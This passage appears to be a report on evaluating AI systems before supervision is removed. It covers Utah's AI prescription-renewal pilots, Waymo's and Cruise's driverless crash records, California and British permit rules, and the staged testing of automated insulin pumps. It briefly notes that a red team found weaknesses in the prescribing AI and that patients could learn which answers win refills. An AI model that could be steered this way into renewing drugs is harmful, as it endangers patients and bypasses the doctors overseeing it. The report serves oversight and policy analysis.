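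In its own memo, the office gives the best answer to this defence, which is that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the AI has only a text conversation. Missing information also matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system handles. The office nevertheless chose a compromise. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would recommend that they share their records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they declined. That would show why patients decline, but the AI could still renew drugs without access to a patient's records.

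Blood thinners were a particular worry. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He often finds that a patient's circumstances have changed after six months. In its memo, the office had already proposed that the AI ask about bruising, blood in the urine and planned operations before each refill of three of these drugs, and escalate if the patient reported any of them. Patients would also start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about 90 days and need up-to-date laboratory results. The AI would no longer renew short courses of steroids.

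The office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. Doctors and pharmacists had reviewed and approved the original list before launch, after cutting several riskier drugs. The later removals suggest that the licensing board's members could have improved the plan if the state had asked them earlier.

The argument for taking some risk is that patients are harmed when they go without medicine. The memo cites an estimate linking this to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, so even by the company's account, easier renewals would leave most of it unsolved. After three months, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

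### An outside test and an independent review

The state also reported that a third-party red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and said that hard limits prevent the AI from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation.

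The agreement rate is little reassurance about such misuse, because most of the patients it covers presumably answered honestly. Someone who wants a drug they shouldn't have may learn which answers lead to a renewal. In phase one a doctor might notice something odd, but in phase three most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor reading the conversation.

By the summer, the state had also started an independent review of the data that Doctronic's doctors had reported. If the outside reviewers re-read approved cases as well as disputed ones, they could correct the main flaw in the 97% figure. They would still need the patients' medical records to find mistakes that both the AI and the company's doctors had made. The state did not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

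Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. By early December, there was no public sign that any group of drugs had moved to phase two. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October. The office can extend it, but on 24 October its FAQ page mentioned neither an extension nor the current phase. If the pilot ended then, Doctronic's final report to the state, covering any harm to patients, was due in late November.

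### Legion, Nolla and August

Utah has since approved several more pilots. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment by October. The table compares the three designs for which the state or the company has given details.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
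| What the AI does | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Starts acne treatment |
| Doctors approve first | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Sampling after that | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly | 10% a month |
| Agreement required | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

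Legion Health signed its agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Its AI is allowed to renew drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must be stable and under a psychiatrist's treatment plan, with no psychiatric hospital stays in the past year. The AI must hand the case to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

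Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed Legion's first test, which requires more than 98% agreement with the reviewing doctors over 250 requests. That allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass by luck about 13% of the time. The strict threshold also puts more pressure on the doctors, because a fifth disagreement would stop the pilot from advancing. If they work for the company, they have a reason to let a borderline case through. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires monthly reports on complaints and harm to patients as well as agreement, which might reveal some of these cases.

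Nolla Health's pilot, announced in October 2026, goes beyond renewals by having an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, after a questionnaire and a face scan from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two doctors must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits the AI to low-risk creams and gels, and excludes minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

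A second independent reviewer can lower the agreement rate as well as raise it. If two doctors each objected to 3% of prescriptions, and their objections were unrelated, both would approve only about 94%. Nolla would then miss its target if the state counted either doctor's objection as a disagreement, whereas Doctronic's method would give an agreement rate of almost 100%. The requirement of no serious adverse events is a weaker test because acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so even a careless prescriber would probably pass.

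Like Doctronic's and Legion's pilots, August AI's covers renewals of existing prescriptions. Its first phase also requires a doctor to approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. None of the three newer pilots appeared to have published results by early December 2026. Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so it could not begin sampling before the end of December.

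## What changed when the supervisors were removed

Once a company takes the supervisors out of its cars, its crash record shows how the software performs with only remote help. Waymo has published the largest such record in the United States, so its data are the best test of whether supervised driving had accurately shown what the software could do.

### Driverless Waymos and human drivers

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. They started with federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or were too minor to call a crash, such as running over small debris. That left 736 crashes from several companies.

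To exclude minor bumps, the researchers read the companies' accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the same crash in a car without costly sensors or a well-known company's name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos. These judgements are subjective, but they are consistent with police involvement, which the reports mentioned in 68% of the crashes marked "yes" and 16% of those marked "no".

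The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
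| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Phoenix accounts for a larger share of Waymo's driving than of human driving, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's own mileage changes the overall result only slightly, to 67%. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it means little. The San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, although Waymo drove mainly in the city.

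Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human drivers, but the difference could be due to chance. Injury crashes were 81% less common, partly because nearly half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this because they had no data on mileage by speed limit.

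The benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, which is the right way to compare a single fleet with everyone else. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Some comparisons express the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis as a multiple of the national crash rate. Those multiples would be about 40% lower if they used the rate of crashed vehicles instead.

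Teoh and colleagues think their method can't keep up as fleets grow, because someone has to read every account. They want NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole accounts and to separate remote driving from remote advice. They also want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, listing supervised and driverless miles separately. Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

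### Waymo's own figures and the objections to them

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury (about three, compared with an expected 58).

Anyone can download Waymo's crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation, but the result depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo raises the police figure to allow for the injury crashes that people don't report, about a third of the total, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The same allowance for unreported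 crashes would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.9. Waymo's own rate in the city was 0.67, which would be 64% lower than that adjusted figure, compared with the 90% reduction that Waymo gives.

*Autonomously Unsafe* (2026), a podcast episode from the Center for Auto Safety, relays critics' complaint that Waymo leaves out crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. That seems mistaken, since Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. The same critics object that the figures rely on outdated versions of the system. This is partly valid, because a running total combines years of data from old software with data from the current version.

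Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records don't count untouched vehicles either, so the rule keeps the comparison consistent, but it also excludes crashes between other people that a badly placed Waymo may have caused. Quartz (2026) reports another reservation, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark covers city streets but not freeways, so the comparison is fair for those streets, but we can learn little from it about other roads.

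The record is still too short to show whether driverless cars are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers. RAND's test required 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has almost covered that distance. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car, and died. The test counts deaths regardless of fault, so it now requires about 435 million miles.

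### Whether the supervised record predicted this one

Early supervised trials seemed to predict how the cars would perform without supervisors. Teoh and Kidd found in 2017 that the cars of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, crashed 64% less often than human drivers when safety drivers were on board. That is very close to the 68% reduction in a newer study of driverless Waymos. But Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles. At the human crash rate in the newer study, people would have about five crashes over that distance, so a 64% reduction amounts to three or four fewer. In a later San Francisco comparison, self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers, which would have supported a much worse forecast for driverless cars.

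Crashes that set off an airbag allow a more direct check in Phoenix, because Waymo estimated there how many its safety drivers had prevented.

| Phoenix | Airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo in 2019, with safety drivers | 0.33 |
| The same, with simulated crashes added | 1.15 |
| Waymo without drivers, up to June 2026 | 0.30 |
| Human drivers | 1.32 |

Treating 0.33 as the software's own rate would have predicted the driverless rate almost exactly, but only by luck. Waymo's simulation implies that without safety drivers, the 2019 software would have had such crashes nearly as often as human drivers do. Since then, the software has presumably improved by about as much as the safety drivers had been helping it. The simulation could also have been too pessimistic, and Waymo now covers more of Phoenix than it did in 2019. The simulated rate of 1.15 is based on only seven crashes,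 but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.46, is above the driverless rate.

Nobody outside Waymo can make this check with more recent data, because the company doesn't publish how far its supervised cars drove. Those cars had 25 crashes of the kind that IIHS thought people would report. That would be about the same crash rate as the driverless cars if the supervised cars drove 20 million miles, and about four times that rate if they drove 5 million, though they may also have been testing newer software in unfamiliar cities.

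### Cars that stop in the wrong place

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either hurt someone or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and may have been partly at fault. It happened near a school in Santa Monica, where the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before it struck a child. Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping in a bad place or for too long.

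In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, the company's rule excludes the crash from its injury rate.

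In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of the area where it could drive and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. Other cars swerved around it for 45 minutes until a tow truck came.

With a safety driver aboard, neither car would have blocked the road for more than a few seconds. The trial would have recorded a takeover and perhaps a routing error, but it wouldn't have shown how long each car would have stayed there or what other drivers would have done. Waymo could have learned more from a test in a safe place where the safety driver waited for remote staff to solve the problem.

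Stopped cars can also get in the way of emergency crews. California's new rules allow emergency officials to order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A safety driver who sees a fire engine moves the car, so a supervised trial shows little about how often a driverless fleet would need such an order.

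### Freeway construction zones

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which a patrol car holds back the traffic behind it. Safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state once before in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). After the ban, Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

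Supervised testing should have been able to reveal the construction problem. Roadworks are common on American freeways, and a safety driver can see cones and barriers in time to steer away. But layouts differ from site to site and can change overnight, so a car that handles a hundred sites correctly may still mishandle the next. Police traffic breaks are much rarer. A safety driver might not meet one in months of testing and, if one did occur, would probably slow down behind the patrol car without waiting to see what the software did.

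*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo can therefore presumably still test on freeways with a safety driver. That would return its freeway driving to an earlier stage, while its cars continue to operate without one on city streets.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In December 2025, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars for a software fault (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*), having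 finished installing the new software on 17 November.

The violations continued after the repair, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to find out whether it had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had counted took place after the repair. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. The query is not a finding that the repair failed, and the total number of incidents remains secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

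NHTSA's "most" may also sound worse than it is. Waymo's cars had driven roughly 150 million driverless miles before the repair. They drove about 120 million more by the end of June 2026 and have driven tens of millions since. If the violation rate had stayed the same, slightly more than half of all incidents would have come after the repair. NHTSA's statement is therefore compatible with a rate that stayed level or fell a little, but an effective repair should have cut the rate sharply.

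A short supervised trial could easily have missed the fault. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 200 of them. That is one violation every 400,000 miles on average, so a 50,000-mile trial would have about a 12% chance of including one. A fleet that drives 15 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would commit nearly 40 in that time.

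The fault's pattern would also have made it harder for a safety driver to catch. Reuters reports that the cars could slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it. A driver who had just watched the car stop correctly might well have relaxed. School officials and people with cameras found the problem. Crash statistics wouldn't have revealed it at any stage, since Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*.

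### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tested its cars with safety drivers in San Francisco for years before it removed the drivers. Its reported disengagement rate in 2019 was close to Waymo's, so the two companies looked about equally advanced. But Cruise's driverless cars later crashed far more often in the city than Waymo's did.

Both companies rewrote much of their software between 2019 and 2023, and Cruise did more of its driving on difficult city streets, so the early reports may have been accurate for 2019. But they didn't indicate how far the two companies would diverge. Cruise's crashes also tended to be more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of them would have been reported to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they didn't have its mileage.

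On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, but the software evidently hadn't detected that someone was under the car.

Cruise's first accounts to regulators did not mention the dragging. Cruise hired a law firm, which found that employees had played officials a video of the crash, in some meetings over a poor connection, without telling them that the car had moved again. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash. According to the California State Assembly,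 Cruise lost both its permit for commercial service and its permit to test without a driver.

Supervised testing was very unlikely to reveal this fault. Crashes that trap someone under a car are rare, and a safety driver would have kept the car still and got out to look. Safety drivers also take over after milder crashes, as soon as the car hits something, so thousands of supervised miles can pass without showing what the software would do next. Engineers have to test that separately, with dummies on a closed track or in simulation. A safety driver would also have been a witness. Without one, regulators depend much more on the company's recordings and its willingness to explain them.

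Waymo had the opposite problem in November 2025. A teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot while braking. It stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its software more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened at Cruise.

### Aurora's observer

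Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora said that Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora also said that the observer would not drive and that its system didn't need one.

Because the request came from a supplier and concerned the truck's parts, the observer's return is weak evidence of how well the software drove. It also makes the record harder to interpret, because miles with an observer are as good as driverless ones for judging the software if the observer really never intervened, but they are supervised miles if the observer was ready to brake in an emergency.

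*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even with no crashes, that distance would be compatible with a rate of one crash every 147,000 miles. In July, Aurora introduced a second generation of driverless trucks, built with a different manufacturer, International (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). A contractor aims to be equipping 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). By October, some autonomous trucks in Texas had no backup driver aboard (Mogg, 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*).

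Aurora's competitor Kodiak still had an observer on the same route in September 2026. The company says its trucks complete the trip without the observer taking control, and it plans to remove the observer by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The trip is about 240 miles, so even after 100 trips in a row without a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as one takeover every 8,000 miles, or about one every 33 trips.

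### Which failures a supervised trial catches

Supervised trials are best at catching errors that are common and look dangerous from the driver's seat, such as drifting towards a cyclist or pulling out in front of a truck. The IIHS data provide some evidence of this. The researchers thought the self-driving car was, or may have been, mainly responsible for 4 of the 53 police-reportable crashes with a safety driver aboard (8%), and for 19 of the 105 without one (18%). We would expect this difference if safety drivers prevent many of the crashes that the software would cause but few of those that other people cause. However, the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, and the two groups include different companies.

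Supervised trials are much worse at showing problems that develop only if nobody steps in. For example, a stopped car may cause no alarm at first but become dangerous because it stays where it is.

Some failures affect a whole fleet at once. In the spring of 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, apparently because the service had shut down. Several crashes seem to have followed. If every car had had a safety driver, most drivers could have taken over and kept going, and the shutdown would have looked like a burst of takeovers on one morning. A small trial also can't show whether a company has enough remote staff to rescue hundreds of cars at the same time.

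Passengers may behave differently when nobody from the company is in the car. A teenager is less likely to open the door at 35 miles an hour with an employee in the front seat, who could also tell him to close it. A trial can also miss problems that depend on the season or on where the cars drive. Only 2 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, so a trial in the same dry cities could finish without any car encountering a flooded street.

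Removing the supervisor also prevents some failures that supervisors cause. In January 2026, a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep in Atlanta with a hand resting on the steering wheel. The weight of the hand kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

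## How trial results decide whether a system may expand

In California, a self-driving car company first judges whether its trial results are good enough to remove its supervisors or add another city, and the DMV then accepts or rejects that judgement. Makers of automated insulin pumps had to complete a longer series of trials before patients could use the pumps at home without researchers checking on them.

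### California's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs three DMV permits: one to test with a safety driver, one to test without a driver, and one for commercial service. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate rules did not change in 2026.

The table gives the automated miles a company must drive on public roads before it can apply for each step. Heavy vehicles are those over 10,000 pounds.

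| Application | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Commercial driverless service | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |
| Expanding an existing permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

California requires a truck company to drive 500,000 miles in each phase, up to 400,000 of which may be on comparable roads outside the state. Aurora, which had driven 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026, would therefore still need 100,000 driverless miles in California before it could apply for commercial service there.

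The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for driverless testing to submit its mileage, its crash reports and hard-braking events from the past year, and an explanation of every system failure in that year. The company must also describe its safety case, including how it tests the software, trains remote staff and investigates incidents. The DMV originally proposed to collect the full safety case but settled for a description because the evidence can be long and highly technical. It can choose whether to have outside experts review the description.

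The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to approve a complete application for commercial service if testing has satisfied the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, so officials have wide discretion. The company must also certify that it is "satisfied" its vehicles are safe. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says that asking for a safety case "preserves the self-certification model", in which the company vouches for its own product.

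### What 50,000 miles does and does not require

The miles must cover the whole operational design domain, so a company that wants to serve a city can't do all its testing on one quiet road. But the rules don't specify how the miles should be divided, so a company could drive 49,800 miles in clear weather and 200 in fog, then apply to operate in both.

There is also no maximum number of crashes, system failures or hard-braking events. A company with five crashes in 50,000 miles may still apply, though the DMV could refuse the application. The company doesn't have to drive those miles with the software it plans to release. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days.

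Driving 50,000 miles is a weak test of crash risk, because even a car five times as dangerous as a human driver would probably finish without a crash. It is more useful for finding common faults. Any fault that occurs at least once every 17,000 miles or so has at least a 95% chance of showing up, if the safety driver notices it or the logs record it.

After approval, a company must apply again for seven kinds of change, such as a new area, type of road, vehicle model or set of operating hours. It does not need to apply again to update the software or to raise the top speed by up to 15 miles an hour. A car approved for 35 miles an hour could therefore drive at 50, and a crash at that speed involves about twice as much energy.

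The DMV had proposed that companies report any material change to their safety case within ten business days. It dropped the idea after companies objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. Officials can still request an updated description, but they may not know when they need one.

Expanding a commercial service can be easier than starting one. A company that wants to add freeways must drive 25,000 test miles across the enlarged domain, but the rules let it use a safety driver for all of them. It could then apply to the DMV without any evidence of how long a car would block a freeway if it stopped with nobody aboard to move it.

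### Restrictions and the way back

The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or order it to put a safety driver back in its cars. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' before restricting or suspending a commercial one. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning someone is likely to suffer a severe injury before an investigation could finish. It did so on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Potter reported.

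If the DMV immediately restricts a company's commercial permit, the company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. The rules set no minimum mileage for this, so a company that had to drive 25,000 miles to add freeways to its permit might regain permission to use them after driving far fewer miles.

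A company must keep its permit for testing with safety drivers for as long as it tests without them, so if the DMV stops the driverless tests, the company can resume supervised testing without a new application. It still needs enough trained safety drivers, and a company that has moved to driverless cars may no longer employ them.

### The British pilots

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" to be authorised, and the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also creates an "authorised self-driving entity", which is legally liable while the car drives itself (newmobility.news, *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides*, 2026).

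That standard is stricter than the averages in most crash comparisons, which include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose these drivers cover 5% of all miles but are involved in a third of all crashes. The remaining drivers then crash about 30% less often than average, so a car would have to beat the average by that much to match them.

Companies don't have to meet the full standard before they begin a pilot. The Act lets the government issue a separate permit for passenger services, including those that use cars still under development. A taxi-like service in London also needs consent from Transport for London, which can refuse even if the national government approves. Ministers announced the scheme on 23 April in the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026). They expected passengers to be able to book rides later in the year, according to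 S&P Global's *Wayve, Uber and Waymo prepare for UK autonomous driving pilot*.

London approved its first rides in August 2026, when the British company Wayve and its partner Uber received licences to carry paying passengers with a licensed driver aboard to supervise. *Tech firm Wayve has got the first licence from TfL to run* reported that more than 100,000 Londoners had registered their interest and that rides were due to start later that year. These licences come under the government's code of practice for trials, not the new permits. The code requires a person who is ready and able to take control, though that person may be outside the car. Connick (2026), an official at the Department for Transport, wrote that the department also relies on the code for trials without passengers.

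California's testing rules allow members of the public to ride in test cars only if the company charges nothing and receives no compensation. London's approach produces evidence from ordinary customers earlier, but it lets the company earn money from a system that still needs a supervisor.

Other companies were at earlier stages. Baidu's Apollo Go cars were being tested in London in August, and Fortune (2026) reported that Baidu planned to work with both Uber and Lyft. Waymo said in January that it planned to open a London passenger service by the third quarter of 2026, but Wayve received the first licence of this kind in August. In the government's announcement, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, Waymo said it hoped to operate through the pilot scheme.

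### How Waymo decides

Most decisions to release new driving software never reach a regulator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo makes these decisions. Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the car's driving behaviour and the way the company runs its fleet. They then combine results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads.

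Waymo's evidence on driving behaviour includes tests in staged emergencies, such as a car pulling out of a side street, and supervised driving on the streets where it wants to operate. When the supervising driver takes over, Waymo simulates what would have happened otherwise. The company also considers cybersecurity, the work of remote staff and problems reported from the road. Reviewers examine each kind of evidence before they reach an overall judgement, so a good crash forecast doesn't automatically make up for a weakness elsewhere.

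To judge how its software handles emergencies, Waymo compares it with a model of a driver who is sober, rested and always watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) tested both in simulated versions of real fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This benchmark is closer than an average crash rate to Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. But the reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers have had, and a self-driving car may fail in ways that people rarely do.

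*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's criteria for approving each new software release, including the predicted risk of collisions and how well the car obeys traffic rules. Waymo therefore reviews software updates that California's rules don't require it to submit. Staff who find a safety problem can take it to a committee of safety, engineering and product leaders, and from there to a Safety Board of senior executives. The board can refuse a release, but its members work for the company that would profit from it. Outsiders can read about the method, but not the results for a particular release or how often the board has refused one.

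### Early clinical trials and cleared devices

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first trials in which an AI advises doctors on live patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems driven by artificial intelligence*. Experts from 18 countries chose its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones through surveys and meetings.

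DECIDE-AI recommends that researchers report how often users disagreed with the AI and why, which errors occurred, how users' performance changed with practice, and whether anyone modified the system during the study. Readers need to know, for example, that the AMIE researchers changed models halfway through their study.

The guideline sets no pass mark, so a trial with frequent dangerous errors could follow it fully by reporting them all. It also covers systems that support a human's decision, so it applies better when a doctor approves each prescription than when an AI issues prescriptions alone. It helps with decisions about expansion mainly by letting outsiders see what happened in a trial. Press accounts of Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, gave percentages without the number of requests behind them.

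In the United States, companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices go through clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance often doesn't require a trial in which doctors use the AI while caring for patients, the kind of study DECIDE-AI covers, so a device can reach hospitals without one.

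After clearance, the manufacturer must generally tell the FDA within 30 days if it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. These reports depend on somebody connecting the harm with the device, which is difficult when an AI has missed a disease. The FDA can also order further studies of some devices.

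A company must also return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed an alternative for planned updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The company states what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the company doesn't need a new application for updates that meet those conditions. California's autonomous driving rules have no equivalent to these plans.

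### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. An automated system measures blood sugar with a sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. Developers moved these systems from hospitals to homes in stages, and in 2012 the FDA published guidance on the evidence it expected at each stage.

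Tests of insulin-dosing software began on computers. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator with 300 virtual patients as a substitute for animal tests. In early hospital trials, people often carried out the software's instructions by hand. Hovorka, Allen and colleagues (2010), in *Manual closed-loop insulin delivery in children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes*, had nurses adjust the pump every 15 minutes as the software advised. In the pooled results, blood sugar was in the target range for 60% of the night, compared with 40% under ordinary pump treatment.

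Researchers then moved their trials to places where patients could live more normally but help was close by. *Nocturnal Glucose Control with an Artificial Pancreas at a Diabetes Camp* (Phillip, Battelino and colleagues, 2013) studied 56 young people at camps in three countries. Each spent one night with an automated system and one with an ordinary pump and sensor. They had seven episodes of low blood sugar on the automated nights and 22 on the others.

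Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first such system to win approval in the United States. It was a hybrid system, meaning that it adjusted background insulin automatically but needed the patient to enter meals. Ly, Roy and colleagues (2015) describe its hospital and camp trials in *Day and Night Closed-Loop Control Using the Integrated Medtronic Hybrid Closed-Loop System in Type 1 Diabetes at Diabetes Camp*. Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues (2016) report the home trial in *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*.

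| Stage | Participants | Length | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 8 | 48 hours | Medical staff |
| Camp | 21, split between the new system and an older pump | 6 days | Camp and study staff |
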